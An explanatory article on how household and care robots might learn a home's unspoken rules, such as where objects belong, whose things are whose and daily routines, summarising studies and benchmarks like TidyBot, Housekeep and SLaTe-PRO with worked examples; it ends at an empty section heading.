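# Household and care robots and the unspoken rules of a home

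## What are the unspoken rules of a home, and what kinds of robot face them?

Household and care robots clean, tidy, fetch, carry or keep watch in the places where people live. Every home has rules that its members rarely write down and may never have said aloud, such as where the scissors go, which door stays shut and whose letters you can move. A new flatmate learns most of them by watching, asking and sometimes getting them wrong. A robot in the home also has to learn these rules or work without them.

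A woman tells her household's robot to clear the dining table before supper. On the table are her cup, her son's half-finished jigsaw, and an opened letter and a bottle of pills that belong to her father, who lives with them. The cup can go in the dishwasher, unless she is still drinking from it. Sweeping the jigsaw into its box would clear the table but undo an afternoon's work. The letter might belong on the father's desk or in the recycling, but the robot would have to read it to find out, and he may mind that more than the clutter. If he takes the pills with supper and looks for them beside his plate, the robot should leave them on the table, unless a toddler is coming to supper.

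Her instruction leaves open which objects she means, where each should go, and whether she is the right person to decide. People fill such gaps from shared norms, though not always in the same way. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports a study in which participants chose the object that a request referred to. Norms shifted their choices. Participants largely agreed when the norm concerned cleanliness in cooking, but less so when it concerned ownership or dealing with hazards first. The father's letter and pills fall into those last two areas, so a robot cannot safely decide what to do with them by working out what most people would do.

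### Norms, preferences, routines and commands

A household norm is an expectation about how to behave in a particular home, which its members share and often never state. The idea is a local version of a broader one. *EgoNormia* (2025) defines physical social norms as shared expectations that govern how people and machines behave towards others in a shared environment. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, give a stricter working definition. For them a norm is an instruction, within a community, to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members both demand this of each other and in fact do it. They write it as a tuple:

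N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, here the family. C is the context (supper is near and the jigsaw is unfinished), and A is the action, such as boxing up the pieces. D_f is how strongly people demand or forbid the action, on a scale that can run from −1 (the firmest prohibition) to +1 (the firmest prescription). P is prevalence, the extent to which people comply.

A norm differs from a preference because people demand that others follow it. A preference is what one person likes, and it need not bind anyone else in the home. As Malle and colleagues point out, many people take milk in their coffee but do not require it of one another. They do require one another to queue at the coffee shop. The definition fits a home somewhat less well, because "enough members" is easy to picture in a city but odd in a family of three, where one person changing their mind can turn a norm back into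 a preference.

A routine is a regular pattern in when and where people in a home do things, such as the father taking his pills at the table at seven. A command is what a person tells the robot to do on one occasion. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) notes that people tend to use household robots less after a few weeks and often stop within six months, and it proposes building robots into family routines as a possible remedy.

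In daily life, one of these can become another. If the woman likes cups rinsed before they go in the dishwasher, and complains often enough that the others start rinsing them, her preference has become a norm. The father's seven o'clock pills are only a routine until the rest of the family starts leaving the bottle by his plate and would object if somebody put it away. "Not the jigsaw" is a command when someone says it to the robot on Monday, but by Thursday the family will expect the robot to know it. The rule lapses when the boy finishes the jigsaw, and nobody thinks to say so.

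A robot's camera can record what people do but not what they demand. By seeing where the pills are every evening, the robot could estimate quite well how common that placement is, but not whether anyone would mind a change. Malle and colleagues warn that learning by observation alone misleads, especially about prohibitions, because people who obey them give a robot few violations to observe. Asking people to list their norms does not fully solve this problem. In one of the team's studies, 80 online participants looked at pictures of settings such as a library, a restaurant and a boardroom, and had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do" there or "not allowed to do". On average, they listed 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per setting. The team therefore expects human teachers to pass on prescriptions more readily. Three of the four objects on the dining table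 involve prohibitions.

The answers were also very specific to their settings. Of the 80 most common prescriptions (ten for each of eight settings), 70 appeared in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. Strangers could recognise these settings from a picture, whereas only three people know the rule about the father's letters.

### What the rules are about

It helps to sort household rules by their subject, since a robot needs different information for each.

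| Subject | Example | At the dining table |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scissors go in the second drawer | Which shelf the cup belongs on |
| Times | No vacuuming during the baby's nap | The pills stay out until after supper |
| Belongings | Nobody throws out another person's things | The letter and the pills are the father's |
| Rooms | The study door stays shut | Whether the robot may carry the letter into his bedroom |
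| Information | Guests do not hear about illnesses | What the letter and the pill label reveal |
| Manner | Knock, keep quiet, do not interrupt | Whether to start while the boy is still at his jigsaw |

A single object can fall under several of these subjects at once, as the pills do. Existing tests for robots cover the subjects unevenly. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for the AI models that plan a robot's actions, has eleven types of task, including washing used dishes, avoiding private rooms, respecting belongings and not interrupting. None concerns the time of day, and only "returning shared objects" comes close to a rule about where things are kept. This is probably because the benchmark ties each norm to something visible in the scene, such as a closed door, and a baby's nap time usually isn't visible.

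Outside the home, roboticists have studied rules of manner the longest, through work on how robots should move among people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends that robots follow social norms for sharing space, for instance by suggesting that a person enter the lift first. It also recommends that they adapt to the context. For example, when a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, delivering the drug matters more than being polite.

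All these rules have general and particular forms. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) distinguishes an abstract norm from its instantiation in a concrete setting. "Leave other people's unfinished work alone" is an abstract norm that holds in many homes. To apply it, a robot has to recognise that 300 loose pieces of cardboard are unfinished work and that they belong to the boy.

### The robots

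Robot vacuums are the most familiar kind. *Service robots see global growth boom*, from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that the makers it sampled sold close to 20 million consumer service robots in 2024. Machines for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning were the largest group. A vacuum without an arm cannot reach the letter on the table, so the rules it faces are about which rooms it may enter, when it may run, and how to treat things people leave on the floor.

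A mobile manipulator can drive or walk and has at least one arm, so unspoken rules about both places and belongings apply to it. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) describes several, including the Stretch, which has a telescoping mast and a soft gripper, and the one-armed Everyday Robot, which turned cleaning commands such as "clear the table" into movements.

Humanoids are mobile manipulators in roughly human shape, and companies are now bringing them into homes. NEO, made by 1X, is 5 feet 5 inches tall and costs at least $20,000, or about $500 a month to rent. Notebookcheck gives the end of 2026 as the target for its first private deliveries in the United States. Owners can book a 1X employee to operate NEO remotely for chores it has not learned, according to The Robot Report. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics hires out humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour in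 a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). A robot hired by the hour faces the same unspoken rules as one that stays in the home, but has much less time to learn them. Opinions differ on how fast humanoids will spread. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) names the home as their possible first destination, while the experts in the CBS News report expect wider adoption to take years.

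Companion and monitoring robots for older people do less with objects and more with information. They give reminders, talk, carry small loads or check that someone is up and about. The older person is the primary user, whom the robot mainly serves. Relatives, guests and carers are secondary users, whom it also affects. Robots for care settings have come to market mostly through institutions. The Gadgeteer's May 2026 round-up lists Labrador's Retriever, which the company delivers to care providers, and the Aeolus Aeo, which works under contract in Japanese eldercare facilities.

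### From camera image to movement

Many current robots divide the work between a planner, the part of the software that chooses the sequence of actions, and a part that produces movement. In the Gemini Robotics 2 family, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images as well as text. It talks with people and plans tasks several minutes long, and a separate model controls the body. The system that Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *π0.5* does both jobs with one model, and the paper sets out the steps clearly enough to follow at the dining table:

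1. The cameras supply images, and the joints report their positions.
2. The model combines these with the command, "clear the table", and writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the cup".
3. From the images and the subtask, it computes a brief run of arm, gripper and wheel movements.
4. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats, with subtasks changing less often than movements.

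In probabilities, leaving out the joint readings:

p(movement, subtask | images, command) = p(movement | images, subtask) × p(subtask | images, command)

The first factor on the right does not contain the command, so the woman's words affect the arm only through the subtask. If she adds "and mind the jigsaw", that can change which subtask the model writes. But if the subtask is just "pick up the cup", her warning is lost, and only what the model learned in training about moving near objects can keep the elbow off the puzzle. The movement instructions contain even less detail. In a worked example from *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the subtask "grasp pot-lid" becomes 22 steps up, 23 left, 23 down, close gripper, with no information about whose pot it is.

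A norm can enter this chain at several points, and the earliest is training. π0.5 learned partly by imitating human demonstrations, and it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data. About 400 hours of that data came from mobile manipulators in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. Such training can teach a robot widespread customs, like putting dishes in the sink, but not the father's views on his letters.

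A household's own rules have to reach the planner as input. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dealings between people and robots, supplies them in a standing text that the model receives before every request. The text contains the household's names for its rooms, the rules that hold all week, and an instruction to check memory when a request touches a person's things, plans or an earlier event. Robot trials give some reason to think that such knowledge belongs in the planner. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 on its own succeeded in 95% of plain pick-and-place trials, but in none of 20 trials where it had to work out the object from a description, such as the thing a child sleeps with (a doll). The paper's own system, Pigey, adds an orchestrating layer and succeeded in all 20. Those trials relied on common knowledge, though,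 and the planner would still have to get a household's private rules from another source.

Other rules can work without the planner's judgement. NEO's owners can mark "no go" zones that the robot will never enter. This works even if nothing in the software explains why the study is off limits, but only for rules that owners can draw on a floor plan.

Malle and colleagues propose a more general method, in which the planner looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the smallest penalty for broken norms. It treats efficiency as another norm, a mild prescription with a force of perhaps 0.3. If boxing up the jigsaw has a force of, say, −0.8, saving a minute does not justify it. The method penalizes violations but does not reward compliance, since otherwise the robot could collect endless reward for the countless prohibitions it isn't breaking.

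### Inferring, confirming and respecting a rule

A robot infers a household norm when it uses evidence about that home to work out an expectation that nobody has told it. Good behaviour is weak evidence of this, because a robot that leaves the boy's jigsaw alone may have learned in training to leave every jigsaw alone in every home. A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes too. *LUDIUS* did this for stated rules by reversing the household rules in 11 episodes. In 56 of 57 cases, a model that had passed under the original rules also passed under the reversed ones. So the models were following the stated rules and not just falling back on custom, but following a stated rule is easier than inferring an unstated one.

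A robot can confirm a rule by asking a person about its guess and adjusting its behaviour to the answer. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took a Pepper robot through different indoor locations, where it learned to recognise each scene and asked a human partner about the norms that applied there. The robot stored the answers using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of representing belief that distinguishes having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence. This distinction helps the robot choose what to ask about next. An answer can correct several kinds of mistake. Malle and colleagues mention misjudging the context (supper is not for an hour), missing a norm (letters stay where they are) and giving a known norm the wrong weight. Pepper had only one partner to ask, but the robot in the dining room must also choose the right person, because the woman gave the command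 but her father is the one to ask about his pills.

Respecting a rule means following it even when that makes the task slower or leaves it incomplete. A robot usually does this by deferring to what the people of the home want, which can mean waiting, asking, stopping or leaving a thing alone. But a robot that defers too much may not get its task done. *NormAct* therefore scores the goal and the norm separately, so that a planner can fail on either. At the dining table, a robot that did well on both might put the cup in the dishwasher, slide the jigsaw to the far end on its board, leave the letter and the pills where they are, and tell the woman why part of the table is still covered.

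## How can a robot learn where things belong?

Rules about places are the easiest household norms for a robot to observe, because people who follow them leave objects where a camera can see them. A robot that opens a drawer and sees scissors has evidence of where they belong without asking anyone. If somebody buys a potato peeler, though, the robot has to infer its place from where other things are kept. Researchers have tried to solve this problem using other people's choices, a few examples from one person, the current state of the room, and people's reasons for putting things where they do.

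Most of this research models the preference of a single user. In a shared kitchen, several people fill the shelves, so an arrangement can reflect one person's preference, a compromise or a household norm, and the systems do not distinguish between these.

### Other people's choices

Online shops use collaborative filtering to recommend products, comparing a customer with others who bought similar things. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies this technique to shelves, with pairs of objects in place of products. A rating of 1 means that a person wants both objects on the same shelf, and 0 means separate shelves. Preferences about pairs carry over from one home to another better than preferences about places, since not every kitchen has a third shelf.

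Suppose Ana stores food by type, while Ben stores things together if he uses them together. In a third person's kitchen, a robot has seen the pasta next to the rice and the tomato sauce on another shelf. It now has to put away coffee, tea and sugar.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | New household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and rice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pasta and tomato sauce | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee and tea | 1 | 0 | ? |
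| Coffee and sugar | 0 | 1 | ? |

Averaging Ana and Ben gives 0.5 for every pair, which is no help. Collaborative filtering instead predicts user j's rating of pair i as

r̂_ij = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j

The term μ is the average of all ratings, which is 0.5 in this table. The term b_i measures how popular the pair is, and b_j measures how readily the user groups things; both are zero here. The vectors s_i and t_j hold a few numbers each. The computer picks these numbers so that the predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible, with a small penalty for large values.

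One number per vector is enough for this table. Ignoring the penalty, let s be 1 for the two same-type pairs and −1 for the two used-together pairs, and let t be 0.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. With these values, the formula reproduces both columns exactly. The new household's two known ratings fit t = 0.5, so the prediction for coffee and tea is 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1, and for coffee and sugar it is 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. The robot therefore puts the coffee with the tea and keeps the sugar somewhere else, although nobody has told it that some people sort by type.

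The real table of ratings had 1,284 users and 179 pairs of groceries, with about 16% of the cells filled. After learning 12 of a new user's ratings, the method predicted 65% of the others exactly (the options were "no", "maybe" and "yes"). Predicting the average rating for everyone was right 50% of the time. Ratings can also contradict each other. Someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. The system therefore links objects in a network, with stronger links for higher ratings, and divides them into shelves by cutting the weakest links. For a product that nobody has rated, it looks for closely related products in the category trees of online shops. This failed for bread and candy, which had no related products among the rated items.

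Abdo and colleagues then had a robot carry two objects at a time from a table to shelves that already held 15 items. Over 25 runs, it chose the correct shelf for 82% of the objects. In a similar task, 15 volunteers completed shelves that strangers had partly filled. They misplaced 7% of the objects when two were left to place and 33% when ten were left. With ten objects to place, the method misplaced 41%. Part of the difficulty is therefore that even a person cannot fully work out a stranger's system from partly filled shelves.

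Knowing which things go together does not tell a robot where to lay a fork. For that, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, trained a neural network called NeatNet on exact positions. They collected arrangements of simulated dining tables, desks and abstract shapes from 75 people, trained on 67 of them and tested on the other eight. One half of the network, the encoder, turns a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, the preference vector. The other half, the decoder, receives this vector and the names of the objects, and tries to put everything back where the person had it. Training reduces

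loss = squared position error + β × (distance of the vector's estimated distribution from a standard bell curve)

The vector is too short to store every position, so the network does best by storing facts that explain many positions at once, such as whether a person is left-handed. When Kapelyukh and Johns plotted the vectors for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters. The second term in the loss keeps the vectors from scattering, which helps the network handle a new person whose vector falls between those of two people it has seen.

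To test NeatNet on a new object, researchers hid one item from a user's example and had the network predict its position. NeatNet missed the fork's true position by 1.2 cm on average, whereas the average position across training users was 15 cm off. For the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet's prediction (1.6 cm off against 2.0 cm), presumably because nearly everybody puts a plate in the same spot.

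The test users rated NeatNet's reconstructions slightly above their own examples, at 8.76 out of 10 against 8.51. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to people putting things down a little crookedly, which the network corrects using patterns learned from other users. This is useful for straightening a fork but riskier for an object that someone has put in an unusual place on purpose, because the network has no separate way to distinguish deliberate placements from careless ones.

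Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, left individuals out and asked what is typical. They recruited 372 online annotators, who looked at an object and a room and said which receptacles they would expect to hold the object in a tidy house, which in an untidy one, and which in neither. Ten people judged each combination. A receptacle counted as correct if more than half of the retained judgements agreed. The team's tidying agent then used a language model, tuned on part of this data, to rank places in simulated houses:

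P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

Where an object belongs depends partly on the room, since a counter is a good place for a plate in the kitchen but a bad one in the bathroom. In results from 2022, one agent got 30% of objects right when it had trained on similar kinds of object, and 23% when it had not. It got everything in a house right in only about 1% of episodes. Poor exploration caused some of the errors.

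The benchmark's findings on human agreement have held up better. Kant and colleagues also tested an ideal agent that always put objects where most annotators said they belonged. On average, only about 65% of annotators agreed with its placements. Agreement was relatively high for tools and stationery, which tend to have a fixed place, and low for fruit, packaged food and medicines. So learning where most people keep their pills doesn't help a robot much in predicting where a particular person keeps them.

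### A few examples from one person

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, did without a database of other people's preferences. They relied on an LLM, which has already learned a great deal about household objects from text, and gave it a handful of examples from the user. It works as follows:

1. The user types in some placements. In the paper's example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet.
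2. The system writes these out as lines of computer code and asks the LLM to add a comment summarising them. The LLM answers that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
3. The LLM receives this summary with a list of new objects. It assigns black socks and navy socks to the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt to the drawer.
4. The system extracts the categories from the summary, here light and dark clothing. An image classifier, CLIP, matches each object on the floor to one of them.
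5. The robot picks up the nearest object, takes it to the chosen receptacle, and places or tosses it in. It repeats this until it finds nothing more on the floor.

The summary helps the robot recognise objects as well as decide where to put them. CLIP recognised 95.5% of objects when choosing among the summary's categories, but 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scene.

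To test the reasoning separately, Wu and colleagues wrote a text benchmark of 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. It contains 672 "seen" placements, which serve as examples, and 672 "unseen" ones for the system to predict. TidyBot placed 91.2% of the unseen objects correctly. The LLM scored 78.5% when it had the examples but didn't summarize them, and 45.6% when it had neither examples nor a summary. Summaries written by a person raised the score to 97.5%, so most of TidyBot's errors came from poor summaries. Sometimes the LLM just listed the example objects, which didn't help it place new ones, or merged "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

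The physical robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Its overhead cameras located 92.5% of the objects, CLIP classified 95.5% of those correctly, and the arm completed 96.2% of its movements, which multiply to the overall 85%. Once an object had been located and assigned a category, the LLM always chose the right receptacle for that category. However, the test room made the task easier, because the researchers had programmed in the position of every receptacle and the cameras could locate the robot by a marker on it.

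In a user study, 40 people from the researchers' institutions compared TidyBot's placements with those of the best alternative method, which matched new objects to the examples by the similarity of their names. Across 960 judgements, they preferred TidyBot in 46.9% and the alternative in 19.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They were judging how well the placements fitted preferences written for the benchmark, and none of them had a robot sort their own clothes. The study therefore shows that people find TidyBot's generalisations sensible, but it didn't test whether they would want a robot to apply them at home.

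TidyBot, whose LLM was a version of GPT-3, is now a historical baseline. Newer systems can learn from images and open closed containers. For *RoboTidy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 500 simulated household scenes and tested a system in which a VLM looks at the containers and their contents, infers how things are sorted, and chooses a container and an action for each new object. With a few examples per scene, the system chose an acceptable container for 94.6% of objects, compared with 85.7% for TidyBot, though TidyBot did better in living rooms (95.1% to 92.4%).

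This improvement is weaker evidence of learning personal preferences than it appears, because annotators had listed every acceptable container for each object and any of them counted as correct. Even without examples, the new system scored 92.7% and TidyBot 90.7%. Examples lowered TidyBot's score, mainly in bedrooms. A method can therefore do very well on *RoboTidy* with common sense alone, whereas on TidyBot's own benchmark common sense placed fewer than half the objects correctly. Handling objects also remained difficult outside the simulator. When Sun and colleagues had a real two-armed robot sort 12 objects into three containers, it succeeded with between four and eight, depending on its training and instructions.

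### The room as it stands

Typing in examples is tedious, and most rooms already contain many. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) presented a system that completes a partly arranged scene without a stated goal, inferring the person's scheme only from where the other objects are. If a kitchen has tinned beans and tinned tomatoes on one shelf and bags of rice and lentils on another, a new tin of chickpeas probably goes with the tins, while a bag of dried chickpeas would go with the rice and lentils. The system clearly outperformed two baselines on new arrangements and on object categories absent from its training data.

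Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, give the robot a memory of how the user arranges objects. The robot gets this prior scene context by observing the user, while the current scene context is where objects are when the robot starts work. It has to weigh both for every object it places.

A robot's memory and its current view of the room can each make up for what the other lacks. Suppose the robot saw a family put its mugs above the kettle in spring, and the family has since moved them to a lower shelf to make room for glasses. A robot that relied on memory would try to squeeze the mugs in among the glasses. One that relied only on the room could see mugs on the lower shelf and put the rest there, but if every mug was in the dishwasher, it couldn't tell from the empty shelf where they belonged.

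It is hard for a robot to infer where things belong from where they are now, because a room that needs tidying contains things that are out of place. A mug on the desk may show that this person keeps mugs there, or it may need to be cleared away. *ConSOR* avoids this problem by starting from objects that somebody has already arranged. In a living room, the robot has to decide for itself which objects are already where they belong and which it should move.

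### Reasons for a placement

Two people may both keep their mugs beside the kettle, one because she makes tea ten times a day and the other because his cupboards are full. If the kettle moves, only her mugs should move with it. A robot that copies arrangements treats both people alike, because their kitchens look the same before the kettle moves.

In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) used four constructs to try to describe why people put things where they do. Spatial practicality means that an object fits well in a place. Habitual convenience means that frequently used things are easy to reach. Semantic coherence means that things used together stay together, and commonsense appropriateness means that an object is where most people would expect it. In an online study, 63 participants dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living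 room. They arranged each room once from scratch and once from an existing layout, then rated how much they agreed with 12 statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine."

The answers grouped roughly as the researchers had expected. People who reported paying more attention to practicality or coherence tended to be more satisfied with the result. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about three times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, and the same increase in habit with nearly twice the odds. Common sense had no clear effect of its own. Fashae and colleagues suggest that it mostly rules out bad places, such as cleaning fluid next to food, and that people choose among the remaining places for other reasons. If so, knowledge of typical placements, which *Housekeep* measures, can keep a robot from making absurd choices but will seldom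 be enough to determine where a particular person wants something.

Participants arranged the same objects very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two people's layouts averaged 0.27, which means that with ten objects, they agreed on where to put about four. Kitchen layouts overlapped more than living room layouts (0.33 against 0.22), probably because a fridge or a sink limits the sensible options.

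The team then built the constructs into a planner. Each construct gives an arrangement X a score between 0 and 1, and the planner looks for the arrangement with the highest weighted total:

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

The weights come from the person's questionnaire. The score for habitual convenience is 1 minus the average squared difference between how often someone uses each object and how easy its place is to reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A kettle in constant use (1.0) in an awkward top cupboard (0.2) has a squared difference of 0.64. A rarely used fondue set (0.1) in the best spot on the worktop (0.9) lowers the score just as much. The planner finds good arrangements by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of placements and spends more time on those that have scored well so far.

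The researchers chose four participants to represent different patterns of weights. For these four, the planner put 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of objects where the person had. Some of its mistakes were absurd, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms and crackers in the fridge in one kitchen. It can make such mistakes because it uses a weighted sum, so a good score on one construct can compensate for a bad score on another. Four hand-picked people are too few to tell how well the method would work in general.

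People can inspect and correct a robot's reasons, an advantage that accuracy does not measure. If the robot explains that it puts the kettle within reach because it is used often, someone can reply that their main concern is a toddler who also reaches for it. One participant mentioned a toddler when explaining a kitchen layout, and another preferred a drawer for the spices because of height. Others cared about looks, which none of the four constructs covers.

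### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most of these tests score robots by counting objects. The main score in *RoboTidy* is the number of objects in an acceptable container divided by the number of objects in the scene, so a sock and a passport count equally. TidyBot's 91.2% implies that it misplaced about 60 of the 672 unseen objects, and the percentage would be the same whether those were T-shirts or bottles of medicine.

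Imagine two robots that each put away 20 objects. One puts two socks in the wrong drawer and scores 90%. The other makes a single mistake, dropping an unpaid tax bill into the recycling, and scores 95%. If finding a sock takes a minute and replacing the bill takes an afternoon of phone calls, say 240 minutes, the robot with the better score has done 120 times the damage. A fairer measure would add up expected costs:

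expected cost = Σ (probability of misplacing object i × cost of misplacing it)

The same sum shows how sure a robot should be before it acts. If recycling a piece of paper saves its owner one minute, and wrongly recycling it loses them 240 minutes, the robot needs to be more than 99.5% sure that the paper is rubbish. No method described here reaches that level overall, which is one reason for a robot to ask or leave the item alone. The harm from a mistake also depends on when somebody notices it. A sock in the wrong drawer turns up within days, but the owner of a misplaced passport may not look for it until the night before a flight.

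Some benchmarks go partway toward scoring mistakes by how serious they are. *Housekeep* has a second score that gives more credit for places that annotators ranked highly, though this score doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake. The annotators for *RoboTidy* considered safety and hygiene when they listed acceptable containers, so a sharp tool belongs in a closed one. But a robot that leaves a knife in an open tray loses no more marks than one that puts a toy in the wrong box.

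A robot can also make the mistake of tidying things that are already where they belong. TidyBot clears everything it finds on the floor, which would include a half-built train set. *Housekeep* makes this error visible because it scores every object the agent picks up, including those that were fine where they were. Kant and colleagues found that in some episodes the agent moved several objects without having come across any that were misplaced. A resident would come home to a less orderly house and not know where to look for the things that had been moved.

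### A rule or one day's convenience?

Another possible explanation for TidyBot's clothes example is that socks go in the drawer and shirts in the closet, and the yellow shirt ended up in the drawer only because the closet was full that day. When Wu and colleagues had the LLM place new clothes without first writing a summary, it put black socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, which fits this explanation. They treat that answer as sensible but inconsistent with the user's preferences. They knew those preferences because they had written the benchmark, but a robot in a home would have to infer them from where the clothes are.

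Suppose, for illustration, that people break their own sorting rule one time in ten. If the rule is about colour, all four placements follow it, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the rule is about type, three follow it and one is a lapse, which has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07. The examples therefore favour colour by nine to one. But if nine times as many people sort clothes by type as by colour, the two explanations are equally likely. Finding another pale shirt in the drawer would then make colour the likelier explanation by nine to one, provided that the shirt got there independently. If both shirts came out of the same laundry basket on the same evening, the second adds almost no evidence.

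Several of the studies suggest that where people put things is an unreliable guide to what they want. One of Fashae and colleagues' participants put things on the coffee table because they did not belong in the living room. A robot learning from that layout would conclude that they belonged on the coffee table. Abdo and colleagues asked 16 people to rate every pair among 11 objects, then arranged the objects to match each person's ratings. Only five people accepted the arrangement as it was, and on average people moved two objects. People may have made some of those changes because of how many shelves the method used, but the researchers also found inconsistencies in the ratings.

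A single misleading placement can also change where a robot puts other things. In a demonstration by Abdo and colleagues, someone moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour. The system updated its model of the user's preferences and predicted that the cake mix and the sugar now belonged on different shelves. That response is correct if the person has reorganised the kitchen. But if somebody only put the coffee there while answering the door, the robot will rearrange the baking supplies needlessly.

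The risk of mistaking a one-off action for a preference grows as robots learn from more of what people do. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, by Li, Jiao and colleagues, describes a system that learns from direct instructions and from the adjustments people make in daily life, including unintentional ones. People therefore have less to explain. But when the system's record of preferences gets too long, an LLM condenses the entries into broader traits. If someone pushes a stack of plates aside to make room for a laptop, the system might record a dislike of stacking and later avoid stacking plates in the cupboards.

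Recording when objects are seen in each place would help a robot tell rules from lapses, since an arrangement that follows a rule should recur on other days and a lapse usually should not. Most of these methods learn from finished arrangements and don't record the time. They would struggle with a bottle of pills that belongs beside a plate at seven every evening and back in the cupboard by eight.

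## How can a robot learn a household's routines?

A robot has to learn a household's routines to tell whether a mug on the desk is in use. At ten in the morning it probably is, but at midnight it is probably left over from the day, and the robot could take it to the kitchen.

### Predicting the next half hour

Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, learn routines purely from the movements of objects, so the robot does not have to recognise what a person is doing. Their system works as follows:

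1. It represents the home as a graph, in which each object has a link to whatever holds it. The mug links to the desk, and the desk to the study.
2. A neural network takes the current graph and the time, and gives a probability for every possible link ten minutes later.
3. The system feeds this prediction back into the network to look further ahead, typically 30 minutes.
4. It takes the most probable place for each object at each step. If an object's place changes, the robot makes that move before the person would.

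The network receives the time as a set of sines and cosines, which act like the hands of several clocks:

sin(2πt/τ), cos(2πt/τ), for τ = 24 hours, 12 hours, 6 hours and so on down to 10 minutes

Treating the time of day as a cycle puts 23:50 close to 00:10, whereas counting minutes from midnight would put them at opposite ends of the scale. The current graph of where objects are matters as much as the time. If breakfast is late and the bowl has only just come out, it will go to the sink next, even at an hour when it is normally back in the cupboard.

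Patel and Chernova trained the network on five simulated households, each with one simulated person in a flat with 108 objects. The routines drew on answers from 21 online workers, who said at what hours they usually do things like showering or laundry, and from 23 people who wrote out the steps of each activity. The network was trained on 50 days of each household and tested on its predictions for another ten. The two baselines were FreMEn, which relies on periodic patterns in time, and Static Semantic, which relies on how often each object is in each place.

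| Method | Used objects: right place | Used objects: wrong place | Used objects: not moved | Unused objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Chernova | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| FreMEn | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Static Semantic | 23.0% | 16.2% | 60.8% | 8.9% |

The new model missed as many chances to help as FreMEn did. But when it moved an object the person was about to use, it chose the right place 91% of the time, compared with 66% for FreMEn. In a flat with 108 objects, moving even 0.8% of the unused ones means nearly one needless move per prediction. Replacing the clock-hand representation of time with a single count of minutes cut the share of correct moves to 24.8%.

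### Watching the person as well

A robot that tracks only objects cannot tell whether someone is still eating breakfast, and may clear the table too early. In *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) therefore present a system, SLaTe-PRO, that also considers what the person is doing. It uses what the person did earlier that day as well, since someone who ate breakfast two hours ago is unlikely to eat it again. They tested the system on three simulated households whose habits varied from day to day, with cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others.

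The system's predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted moves that were right with the share of actual moves that were predicted (1 is perfect). The older model scored 0.43. History raised this to 0.52, and labels such as "breakfast" raised it to 0.57. Allowing the robot one question per prediction raised it to 0.60. The labels came from the simulator, but most of the gain remained when a quarter of them were missing.

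Performance depended largely on how regular the person's routine was. In one household, the time of toothbrushing varied by only about five minutes, and every method scored 0.97 on the toothpaste. For activities whose starting times varied by more than an hour, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.43, or 0.49 when it could ask questions. Patel and colleagues found that some choices had no observable cue, so even a perfect record of the past would not let the robot predict them reliably. The person's answers could also lead to wrong predictions. When told that the person did not want cereal, SLaTe-PRO sometimes predicted oatmeal because it still gave breakfast a high probability.

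A robot may not need a complex model to learn much of a household's routine. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) counted which activities and objects had followed which. By their scoring, this method reached 0.72 after about eight seconds of training, while SLaTe-PRO reached 0.74 after more than three hours. An LLM without the household's history scored zero at naming the next object, so common sense is little help in predicting what one person will pick up next.

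### What changes when the robot acts

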